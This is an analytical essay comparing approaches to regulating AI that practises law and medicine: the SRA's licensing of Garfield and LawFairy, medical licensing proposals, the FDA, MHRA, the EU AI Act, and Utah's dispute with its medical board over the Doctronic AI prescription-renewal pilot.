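The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) holds named solicitors responsible for all the AI system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must carry insurance, like every firm the SRA regulates. The SRA also required closer oversight of claims during the launch and said it would monitor the firm's progress.

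Young has changed how he talks about checking documents as the firm has grown. At the launch he was looking at every document himself, but planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he said that a qualified solicitor checked each document before it went out, and that he would recruit more solicitors if he could not keep up. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reported that by April 2026 a lawyer was still checking documents drafted by language models but seldom had to adjust anything. Young told Thomas that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

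He may be right. But good software and an inattentive reviewer would both produce few corrections, so the correction rate alone can't show which is the cause. If the firm moves to sampling, the SRA will need independent evidence of how often the drafts are wrong.

Garfield won its first trial in 2026, when Wandsworth County Court awarded a freelance HR consultant £7,000 and dismissed a counterclaim against her. The software prepared the claim, the reply to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle, according to Slaughter and May's *first court case win for ai powered law firm*. A human barrister argued the case. The firm said clients had started more than 600 claims and it had recovered or resolved over £500,000 in just over a year. These figures suggest the service is useful. To judge whether it is safe, the SRA would also want to know how many claims the courts rejected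 and how many people received a demand for money they did not owe. These people are not the firm's clients and never agreed to deal with an AI system.

### LawFairy

In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which assesses whether people qualify for British visas, settlement or citizenship. Anyone in England may generally give legal advice, but a company needs some form of authorisation to advise on immigration.

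LawFairy (2026) describes its model as "fully deterministic", meaning the same facts always lead to the same result. Its founder, Raj Panasar, is a former corporate lawyer who learned to code and wrote immigration law into the software as structured decision paths. Generative AI helps run the interface but does not decide the legal conclusions. Panasar told the Law Gazette that AI which produces statistically likely answers is "fundamentally unsuitable for regulated legal work".

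According to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, Panasar thinks LawFairy's system needs no ongoing supervision because testers, including immigration lawyers, have run it thousands of times. He will adjust its rules when the law changes. He called the SRA's process rigorous, and said the key moment came when its staff understood that the rules were embedded in the system and that they could audit its decisions. The SRA had publicised specific limits on Garfield's software, but a spokesperson said it had authorised LawFairy "in the same way we authorise any law firm we regulate".

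LawFairy's decision system may not be AI. The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (August 2026) defines AI as technology that can produce outputs nobody explicitly determined or programmed in advance. Panasar's decision paths fall outside that definition, and he prefers not to call them AI. The same notice cites a rule that someone who has practised as a lawyer for at least three years must supervise a firm's regulated work. That rule fits Panasar's view only if supervising a rule-based system means keeping its rules correct rather than reading each report.

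Software of this kind does not invent cases, but Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warned that it might not notice when a person's circumstances trigger an exception or a discretion that its rules leave out. Sebastian Jenks, LawFairy's head of commercial, replied that the system flags cases that need judgement for human input, such as those that depend on whether the applicant is believable. Flagging should work for the exceptions that Panasar anticipated, but it offers less protection against others.

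LawFairy's first completed consumer case shows how it divides work with lawyers. An immigration adviser had prepared a Swiss man's application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy's software assessment, which costs £149, identified the right one and explained why, and the company referred him to a solicitor the same day. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that the solicitor found and dealt with further unresolved issues before the application was approved in September. LawFairy chose which case to publicise, so we can't infer from it how the other assessments turned out.

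### What the SRA licensed

According to an article in the journal of the Law Society of Scotland, the SRA authorised Garfield because of the architecture of its AI assistant, not the strength of its lawyers. That may be what interested the SRA, but the company holds the licence, not the assistant.

The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* shows that Garfield.Law Limited has held a licence since 14 March 2025, about two months before the announcement. Young is its head of legal practice and its head of finance and administration. The licence covers five of the six reserved legal activities, including probate and appearing in court, so it extends well beyond small debts. The listed terms are general and mention neither a model nor the ban on proposing case law. The SRA's announced limits therefore seem to rest on the firm's assurances and general duties. Young has suggested housing disrepair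 claims as a next step, and nothing in the published terms would stop him, although the SRA can impose further obligations.

Licensing the company has practical advantages. The company has insurance and a solicitor whose career is at stake, and the SRA could license it under existing law. Licensing the software would require new legislation, because English law doesn't recognise software as a person. After a High Court ruling cast doubt on whether unqualified staff could conduct litigation under a solicitor's supervision, Young argued that the software cannot conduct litigation in the statutory sense because it is not a "person" under the Legal Services Act.

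Other places could not easily copy the English approach. The SRA can license firms with non-lawyer owners, and Garfield has a physicist co-founder and outside investors. Most American states forbid non-lawyers to own law firms, so a bar regulator there could not license a firm like Garfield. Thomas reported in April that no other jurisdiction had followed the SRA, though Utah and Arizona were allowing new kinds of legal business. The SRA has continued to approve firms built around AI. *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that one of them, Conclusive Legal, opened in November with fixed-price litigation and a promise to be "human first".

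### Proposals for medicine

Two American proposals would extend licensing to AI that practises medicine. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues published one in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Their proposal is meant to fill a gap left by a 2016 law, according to a Medscape article reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026). The law exempted software that only supports a clinician's decision from regulation as a medical device, and nearly all the new AI platforms classify themselves that way.

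Bressman would have AI follow a doctor's route to independence:

1. Training the model would take the place of medical school.
2. Use under close supervision would stand in for internship and residency.
3. The model would have to pass certain exams.
4. Something like continuing education would keep it from straying from its intended purposes.

The Medscape article does not name the body that would issue the licence. Its headline mentions the FDA, but Bressman presented the idea as an alternative to the FDA's current pathways and said that oversight after release was "not the strength of the FDA". State medical boards already license people in roughly this way, but if they licensed AI the same way, a system sold nationwide would need a licence from every state unless the states recognised one another's.

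Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, found the idea interesting but doubted that regulators could simply adapt doctors' exams. A person who passes a hard exam can usually be trusted with easier work, but a model may do very well on one test and fail badly on another. An exam for AI would therefore have to cover much more of the job than a doctor's exam does.

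The other proposal is a complete model bill, *The AI Medical Services Act*, from the Cicero Institute, a free-market think tank in Texas. The bill would create a new type of healthcare provider, a company with a state licence to run clinical AI. Every fully autonomous system would need a licence, as would supervised systems that order drugs or tests. Licensed systems could prescribe drugs other than controlled substances.

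New licensees would start in a regulatory sandbox with a provisional licence lasting up to two years. They would need malpractice insurance, a medical director, a bond of at least $50,000 and a plan for closing down safely. During this period the state could cap the number of patients or require physicians to review a set number of cases. To gain a full licence, a company would have to show that its system performed at least as well as a reasonably careful human in the same specialty.

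These conditions have some large gaps. The caps on patients and places would not apply to patients who consent, have a physician's referral or attestation, and meet one of several tests of need, such as living in an area short of health professionals or having several chronic conditions. If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, or 120 if the application needed an ethics review, the company could get a temporary provisional licence by swearing that it met the requirements.

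The bill would license AI services much as professionals are licensed, but it would give exclusive authority to a new Board of Autonomous Medical Practice. Medical boards could not restrict the lawful use of a licensed service. The governor would appoint the new board's eleven members and could remove them at any time. One would be a physician, and four would be at-large members with expertise in fields such as AI, health technology or patient safety. Any rule that materially restricted what licensed AI could do would need a two-thirds vote, or eight members, so the four at-large members could block it by themselves. The stated purpose is to stop doctors from protecting their own market.

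| | English law firms | Bressman's proposal | Cicero Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the licence | The law firm, which in both cases also built the software | The AI system, treated like a trainee doctor | The company that runs the service, whether a developer or a clinic |
| Who grants it | The existing professional regulator | Left open in the Medscape article | A new board that the governor appoints |
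| Route to more freedom | No formal stages; the SRA wanted closer oversight of Garfield at launch | Supervised use, exams, then continuing education | Up to two years on a provisional licence |
| Who answers for errors | Named solicitors and the insured firm | Left open in the Medscape article | The company; its medical director is not automatically liable |

A state that liked the bill's conditions but not its board could give the same powers to its medical board and let it hire technical staff. This would come closest to what supporters of professional licensing want. No American medical board yet has a model to follow, but the FSMB is working on guidance. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), issued on 19 May, announced a group on regulating AI in medical practice. Its members are to come from state medical boards, with outside experts and "key stakeholders"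 in healthcare, regulation and new technology. The FSMB said it would announce the membership and timetable in the coming months.

The workgroup is to write a report and draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular attention to AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. It will look at state sandboxes, AI services sold directly to patients and the evidence on safety. Its topics include "applicable standards of care for AI tools", a change from 2024, when the FSMB told boards that they had authority over the physician and not the tool. A board would still need its legislature's permission to license software.

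### When the software changes

Critics of licensing point out that it relies on the licence holder staying much the same. Doctors usually change slowly enough for renewals and continuing education to keep up, but a developer that replaced the model behind a service would keep the old licence. The new model may be better on average but worse for some group of patients, without the regulator knowing.

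Licensing the firm partly answers the objection, because the firm remains responsible for every version of its software. The SRA's rules also require it to have effective systems for managing risk and supervising work. But the regulator may not learn of a change to the software until it causes a problem. Garfield's published licence does not name a model, so the firm could switch models without its entry on the register changing.

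The Cicero Institute's bill is stricter. Companies would have to keep, for two years, a copy of every version they used, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its instructions, so that an auditor could replay a decision. They would also file annual performance reports and report serious incidents, and the board could suspend a licence if performance slipped. These records would make investigations much easier than they are with human doctors, whose reasoning cannot be replayed. The bill would be less effective at preventing harm, since an annual report might arrive months after a bad update. Some companies could not comply, because those that rent their model from a large AI developer usually have no access to the weights.

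LawFairy's approach largely avoids the problem, because its legal rules stay the same until someone edits them. The SRA could ask for a list of the edits. But British immigration rules change often, and one wrong edit would affect everyone who used LawFairy for that immigration route.

A better licence would specify the software version and which changes need permission. For example, the company might be free to reword its screens but have to notify the regulator and repeat its tests before replacing the model. This would slow improvements, including some that make patients safer. The regulator would also need someone who could tell a minor change from a major one. So the objection is stronger against licences that ignore the software, as England's published ones appear to, than against licensing itself.

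### Discipline without a person

Another objection is that discipline depends on how people respond to it. A solicitor who faces a tribunal risks disgrace and the loss of her living, and other solicitors hear about it and take more care. A reprimand will not improve software, which can't feel shame.

Supporters can reply that regulators would discipline the company and the people who run it. Young has as much to lose as any other solicitor if Garfield sends out defective claims. The SRA already investigates people for errors involving AI. It received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal. Its warning notice says that solicitors who ignore it risk disciplinary action.

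Software is also easier to correct than people in one respect, because a company can fix a fault for every patient, while a board that retrains a careless doctor improves only that doctor. Suspending the company's licence would stop all copies of the software at once. Both points are slightly weaker than they sound, because retraining a model can introduce new faults.

The reply works best where a particular person has a lot to lose, and the Cicero Institute's bill is weak on this point. The medical director would be responsible for overseeing safety but would not automatically be liable for what the system does. The company's other designated official would handle compliance and legal papers, and need not be a clinician. Most of the pressure would therefore be financial, and a company with many thousands of patients might treat a fine as a business cost. The insurance and the bond would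 help to compensate patients but do little to make anyone more careful.

Lund also doubts that client complaints systems are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgement. In England a dissatisfied individual can still complain about an authorised firm to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order the firm to put things right. The ombudsman can compare LawFairy's answer with the immigration rules without knowing who was to blame. It would be harder to decide whether the firm deserved punishment, because that depends on how well it built and tested the system.

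Suspension may also become harder to use as a service grows. If one company handles most of the prescription renewals in a rural county, suspending it could leave patients without their medicine. The bill would require a closing company to hand over its patients' data within 72 hours, but the patients would still need doctors to renew their prescriptions. A regulator would therefore need milder sanctions as well. The bill allows probation and restricted licences, so its board could require physicians to approve every renewal again until the company fixed the fault. Medical boards do something similar with doctors on probation. This restriction would help patients only if the company could find enough physicians at short notice.

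## The case for a specialist technology regulator

A medical board or bar regulator would have to find people able to examine software before it could license any. Supporters of a specialist technology regulator would rather give the job to a body that already employs such people. This body would assess the technology itself, for one sector or for all, as the FDA does for medical devices in the United States.

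Supporters argue partly that a specialist regulator could reach developers whom professional boards cannot. A medical board that traces a run of bad prescription renewals to a software fault can discipline doctors in its own state, but the developer may be based elsewhere and hold no licence that the board could revoke. A device regulator can demand the developer's test results and make it correct every copy of the software. It can also keep a permanent staff of engineers and statisticians, who would have too little to do at most state boards. Developers may benefit too. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, argues that much of the innovation people hope for cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to evaluate AI.

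### Doing the work once

A central regulator would also save money. Suppose studying a model properly, including how its developer trained it and how often it invents facts, costs $500,000, and testing it in one professional use costs another $100,000. If 50 state medical boards each did this for the same prescription system, they would spend $30 million in total. A national regulator could do it once for $600,000. These figures are invented, but one regulator would spend a fiftieth of the total whatever the real costs were.

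The saving across professions is smaller. If a medical, a legal and an accountancy product all run on the same model, one regulator could study the model once but would still have to test each product. On the same figures, it would spend $800,000, against $1.8 million for three separate regulators. If the model cost $100,000 to study and each product cost $500,000 to test, the single regulator would spend $1.6 million and save only $200,000. Scale is therefore a much stronger argument for giving medicine one technology regulator rather than 50 than for having medicine, law and accountancy share one.

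A national regulator could also spot rare faults more easily. Suppose a prescription system makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 20,000, and each state has 10,000 renewals a year. A state board would see about one case every two years and might put it down to bad luck. A national regulator would see about 25 a year across the 50 states, if they were reported.

A mistake by a national regulator could endanger patients in every state. If 50 state boards judged a system separately, one careless board would endanger patients only in its own state. Supporters of a national regulator can reply that boards without engineers would not make 50 separate judgements, because most would rely on the developer's figures or copy a larger state.

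### Four bodies compared

The FDA, its British counterpart the MHRA, the UK's AI Security Institute and the national authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act all assess technology, but their powers differ greatly.

| | What it examines | What it can order | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Whether a device is safe and effective for a stated use | Refusal of permission to sell; recalls | Software outside the legal definition of a device; the skill of the person using it |
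| MHRA | Manufacturers' compliance and reports of harm; private "approved bodies" assess riskier devices before sale | Suspension of sales; recalls | Many transcription and drafting tools; most checks on the lowest-risk devices before sale |
| EU national authorities | Developers' documents, data and safeguards for high-risk AI | Corrections, withdrawal and fines, once the duties apply | Most software that lawyers and accountants use |
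| AI Security Institute | The most advanced general-purpose models, for severe dangers | Nothing | Ordinary professional work |

### How the FDA reviews AI

The FDA sorts devices by risk. For most AI devices, the company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device needs more evidence, and the riskiest devices usually need clinical trials. FDA staff mainly assess the evidence the company submits, and do not normally run the software on cases of their own.

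The FDA's tally of AI-enabled devices stood at 1,430 in May, according to *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026). No medical board has comparable experience, though the FDA's experience is uneven. In autumn 2025, when the tally was about 1,200, the head of the FDA's device centre said none of the devices involved AI for mental health conditions.

The FDA can also authorise changes to software before they are made, so that companies can update it after approval. Since 2022 the law has let companies submit a predetermined change control plan. The company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result would be good enough, and assesses the risks to patients. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, it could retrain a scan-reading program on images from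 more hospitals, as long as the new version found at least as many tumours on a fixed set of test cases. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The SRA's licences for AI law firms contain no similar provision.

It is unclear how many people the FDA now has to review AI. In February 2025 the Trump administration cut jobs at the agency's device centre, and within days the agency was asking some of the dismissed staff to return. Further cuts across the FDA followed that spring. The government said these would spare reviewers, but reviewers depend on colleagues who develop test methods and write policy.

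### What the FDA leaves out

Under the 2016 law that exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explain, a program is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
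3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to her.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the third condition. Previously, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to regulate such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it does not define. It also removed a statement that software for time-critical decisions fails the third condition, according to the National Law Review. Such software might still fail the fourth, since a doctor in a hurry may not have time to review its reasoning.

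Lazarus (2026), a physician, writes in *FDA loosens AI oversight* that the FDA's change corrected a real problem, because developers had been padding their lists with options no sensible doctor would choose. But he expects that busy doctors will often not inspect the reasoning, and that commercial pressure will affect which recommendations companies call appropriate.

The exemption makes sense only if a professional reviews the advice, so it fits AI tools and should not cover AI practitioners. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, told Payne that the exceptions do not apply to autonomous AI. The FDA's summary, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to device software that patients use themselves. On paper, this divides oversight clearly, with medical boards overseeing doctors who use exempt tools and the FDA reviewing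 software that acts alone.

In practice the FDA has avoided regulating software that acts alone. It would not tell Payne whether "doctor" chatbots fall under its rules. A lawyer in the same article said the agency considered Utah's prescribing pilot outside its purview. Utah's AI office can suspend state rules for a trial but cannot waive federal device law, as the law professor Sara Gerke pointed out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Chris Robertson of Boston University thinks Congress clearly gave the FDA authority here and that the agency is giving companies "carte blanche". If he is right, the FDA has chosen not to use a legal power that medical boards would need a new statute to get.

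### The MHRA's trials

The MHRA has been studying AI devices in a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and selected seven products from 51 applications, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

TORTUS listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. A trial examined how often its output went beyond documentation into something closer to clinical advice. About 39% of notes from real consultations showed signs of output beyond the product's stated purpose without active safeguards, compared with 20% with them. A disclaimer made no difference to what the software could produce.

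The developer tested two safeguards in a simulated setting and then in real use. The first removed invented content and worked in both. The second guarded against malicious instructions from users. It did well in simulation but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors were not trying to manipulate their note-taker. A regulator that looked only at the simulated results would have overrated it. This is good evidence for having technical staff who know which tests to ask for, although the developer ran the tests, while the MHRA framed the questions and compared results across products.

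The Airlock also produced evidence on whether professionals keep checking AI output. TORTUS reached a precision score of 0.989 in real use, and participants in the MHRA's workshops warned that doctors may look less carefully at software that is nearly always right. The MHRA concluded that human review may become a weaker safeguard over time. Participants suggested tracking how long doctors spend on each output and how much they edit it. A medical board that waits for complaints doesn't have this data, whereas a device regulator could require the manufacturer to collect it.

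Britain is behind America in approving updates in advance. A draft regulation published in 2026 would allow it through change control plans, but only for devices that an approved body assesses. An NHS tool that summarises hospital stays showed how a plan might work. Its developers set separate triggers and tests for changes to the prompts, reference data, underlying model and monitoring. Changes that fail their tests do not go ahead.

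The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body set up by the MHRA in September 2025, took evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later. The most novel is a staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, which would ease as it performed well in real use. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, and fines for manufacturers that break the law.

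The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but so far this is mostly a plan. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) lists draft guidance on changing devices, due by the end of December, and a full timetable, due by spring 2027.

The commission's members advised that AI agents, like human professionals, should show their capability over time before taking on riskier work, according to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026). Eric Bressman's proposal for licensing clinical AI includes much the same progression, so supporters of the two approaches disagree more about who should supervise a new system than about how to do it.

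### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to creating technology regulators for every sector. Each member state must name authorities to enforce it and give them enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and risks to health and safety. Professional regulators rarely have to meet such a requirement. But the Act does not require these authorities to know how doctors, lawyers or accountants work.

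Its strictest duties apply to uses that it classes as high-risk, where developers must manage risks, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. The 2024 list includes AI used to help courts research or apply the law, to sort emergency patients by urgency, and to help governments assess visa applications. AI in medical devices that need outside assessment also counts. A program that drafts a solicitor's claim or looks for fraud in company accounts generally does not. A service like LawFairy's, which tells visa applicants whether they qualify, probably would not be high-risk either, although software that helps an immigration office assess their applications would be.

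These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, a delay of 16 months, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. Bans on a few practices already apply, as do duties on developers of general-purpose models.

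In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only bought time. People who think the Act is too weak could make the same complaint about the delay. It is too early to tell from Europe's experience whether authorities of this kind do the job well.

### Expertise without power

The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, has plenty of technical expertise but no regulatory power. Its researchers test the most advanced models with the developers' agreement, often before release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it cannot license a model or stop a company from releasing one.

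Its tests concern the model itself, the part of the work that professions could most easily share. They would not show whether the model renews prescriptions safely or knows the limitation period for a debt. To test that, someone would have to write cases from medical or legal practice and decide which answers were acceptable.

### What law and accountancy have

Consumer protection law is the closest equivalent to FDA oversight for legal software in the United States. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement that became final in 2025, the company paid $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. Because the case was about advertising, a company that made no such claims could sell the same software untested.

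Accountancy has slightly more software testing. The US Internal Revenue Service tests tax software before accepting electronic returns from it. Developers submit sample returns, and the agency checks that they arrive in the right format with few arithmetical errors. A program could pass and still recommend a deduction that the law does not allow.

The PCAOB and the FRC can reach audit software only through the firms they inspect, so if ten firms buy the same program, each has to satisfy itself that it works. A technology regulator could remove this duplication. The case for one is therefore stronger in auditing than in medicine, where the FDA already reviews some software.

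A product regulator for law would be harder to create because someone would have to define the product. Medical device law covers software whose purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A similar test for legal software might cover a word processor with a template for wills, or a general chatbot that answers a question about a lease.

### Can engineers judge professional work?

The main objection to a technology regulator is that its staff may not know what good professional work looks like. The Airlock trials raised several questions that software expertise could not settle. Some experts wanted an automated note-taker to make fewer than one error in 100, but the clinicians among them admitted they could not guarantee this accuracy in their own notes. They also pointed out that the seriousness of an error is often clear only afterwards. So the acceptable error rate depends on what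 doctors achieve now and which mistakes hurt patients.

Octopath, a program that examines tissue samples for cancer, found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. If they were, agreement with pathologists is a poor measure of the program's accuracy. Deciding when to stop treating pathologists' counts as correct takes knowledge of pathology as well as statistics.

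Changes in how people work can also matter more than changes in the software. DeepX, which helps to triage skin lesions, explored whether clinicians could stop confirming some of its results. This might greatly change the risk to patients, but comparing the code before and after would not reveal it because the model would stay the same.

Technology regulators can reply that they hire professionals too. The FDA employs physicians and consults outside specialists, the Airlock's expert committee includes the NHS, and two practising NHS doctors led the national commission. This is convincing in medicine, where device regulators have had decades to build such teams. A new regulator of legal AI would have to hire lawyers, and might end up much like a bar regulator that had hired engineers.

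Even a well-staffed product regulator can assess only part of the risk, because the same software can be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission wants hospitals, professionals and manufacturers to share responsibility so that frontline staff do not carry all of it. Professional regulators would keep a role. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the GMC and other health regulators, has been bringing them together to discuss AI (*PSA welcomes National AI Commission report*, 2026).

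### Products that escape the definition

A device regulator has no authority over software that is not a device. In Britain, programs that only transcribe consultations, summarise them, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review fall outside the device rules. The TORTUS trial found that note-taking software can drift towards giving clinical advice without anyone intending it to.

Companies can also move gradually from wellness products into medical devices. Numan, a weight-loss company, brought a wellness assistant to the Airlock. Each of its features seemed harmless, but workshop participants began to see it as a medical device once it combined clinician-reviewed blood results, long-term memory of the patient and advice tailored to their condition. A regulator that reviewed the features one at a time could have missed this.

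Manufacturers can also declare, without any independent check, that their products belong in the lowest-risk class, and the commission found many AI products in that class. As a result, regulators know little about the risks and benefits of these products.

The obvious remedy is to change the definition and the classes, and the commission recommended both. A definition that covered Numan's assistant but excluded a step-counting app would be hard to write. The participants' judgements offer some guidance, since they gave more weight to what a product did in practice than to how its maker described it.

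Professional regulators have an advantage because unauthorised practice depends on what someone does and claims to be. Pennsylvania could sue over chatbots that posed as licensed clinicians without first proving that the chatbots were medical devices.

### Politics and budgets

Technology regulators' standards can change quickly when the government changes. In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that relaxed positions it had defended a year earlier, when it rejected a petition on the subject. The day after issuing the new guidance, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Martin Makary, as FDA commissioner, announced plans to drop at least half of the agency's guidance on digital health, the newsletter The Compliance Signal reported.

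Lazarus gives good reasons for part of this relaxation. The concern is that an agency's new leaders can change its guidance without asking Congress, because guidance sets out how the agency means to use its powers. If 50 medical boards had held the same standards, a president could not have changed them all in a week.

Supporters can point out that professional regulators are also exposed to politics, since governors appoint most medical boards and the SEC removed most of the PCAOB's members in 2026. Legislators could protect a specialist regulator by putting its main duties in statute and giving it its own income. Fees from device makers already pay for part of the FDA's reviews, which protects it somewhat from budget cuts but makes it partly dependent on the companies it reviews. Statutory duties are harder to weaken than guidance, but the EU postponed the main duties in its legislation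 before they took effect.

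## Utah's AI prescribing pilots and the dispute with its medical board

Utah is the clearest case so far of a technology office and a medical board disagreeing about an AI system. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy let it start operating in January 2026. In April the state's medical board asked the state to suspend it immediately, and the state refused.

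### An office that can waive rules

Utah's legislature created the AI office in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox. A company in any industry can ask the office to temporarily lift particular state rules that might block a product it wants to try out. In return, the company accepts conditions and hands over data. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Zach Boyd, the office's director, calls this arrangement a "temporary custom regulated environment" lasting one to three years. Banta's *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (2026) explains that officials use the pilots to work out where the state needs more regulation. The office therefore does research as well as regulating, and a pilot has to start before the office can learn from it.

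Utah's AI office cannot waive medical licensing rules without the agency that enforces them, the Division of Professional Licensing, which sits in the same Department of Commerce. The medical board, unlike its counterparts in many states, only advises the division. The division, which has the legal power to discipline doctors, signed the Doctronic agreement alongside the AI office, so the later dispute was between the division and its own medical advisers.

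### The Doctronic agreement

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is titled a draft, but all three parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. Its main effect is that the division agrees not to enforce certain laws. The division will take no action for unauthorised practice when Doctronic's software authorises a renewal within the agreement's terms. It will also take no action against the licensed clinician named on each prescription, as long as that person only serves as the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, and the AI office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

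The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy. If they conflict or raise a safety concern, the case goes to a physician. The patient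 or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system. The early price was $4 a renewal, according to IT Brief UK.

Physicians working for Doctronic check the software less and less as the pilot goes on:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
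3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, study the escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

Under the agreement, the first review period covers 250 patients, so someone who renews three drugs counts once. Press accounts often get this wrong. Some count 250 cases, and IT Brief UK describes a separate review period for each category of medicine.

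Doctronic must send the AI office a monthly report of how many renewals it approved and refused, and how often physicians agreed with the software in each group. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including the concordance rate (the share of cases in which software and physician reach the same decision), but it sets no rate at which the pilot would move on and none at which it would end.

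Before the launch, Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video and telephone visits, in which the software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's chief executives were among the study's authors. The study tested a different task from the pilot's, and treating a sore throat well is weak evidence that a system can tell when a patient should stop taking a blood thinner.

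### The letter and the reply

Doctronic promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the state medical board, and presented the trial as a chance for the board to learn and to write policy. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote on 20 April that it had heard of the agreement only once the system was live. The board dated the agreement to 6 January, the day of the public announcement, but it had been signed more than ten weeks earlier.

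Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They mainly argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, without which patients could stay on the wrong treatment "for months or years". Campaign groups took up this argument that summer. The members wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all proposals before launch, and accused the state of putting "AI or other financial motivations" before patients' safety. They strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately, pending further discussion.

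The state answered the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the head of the licensing division, Mark Steinagel, reminded members that the board "serves in an advisory capacity". They added in a footnote that it may issue such letters only from public meetings. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggested changes. They said the pilot was operating safely because a physician was still approving every renewal, and that it would continue. They invited the board to look at the data as it came in, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists who could help.

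The board's safety objection concerned what the software would do once doctors stepped back, while the state's reply concerned what it was doing when doctors still approved every prescription. The state had the stronger argument about April, since suspending the service then would have prevented few bad renewals. But the purpose of the pilot was to move past that phase, and the state said little in its reply about how anyone would know it was safe to do so. The software had to show "consistent safety" first, which is a sensible condition, but it included no numerical threshold.

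The law firm Hooper Lundy reads the dispute as one over who is best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. Both sides agreed that doctors should review such plans, so they disagreed only about which doctors. The AI office picks clinicians who practise in the relevant field, and may well find a better reviewer for a heart drug than a general board can supply. But the office also decides what to ask them and which of their suggestions to take. Board members answer to a public body and can object in public without being asked, as Utah's did.

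### Results so far

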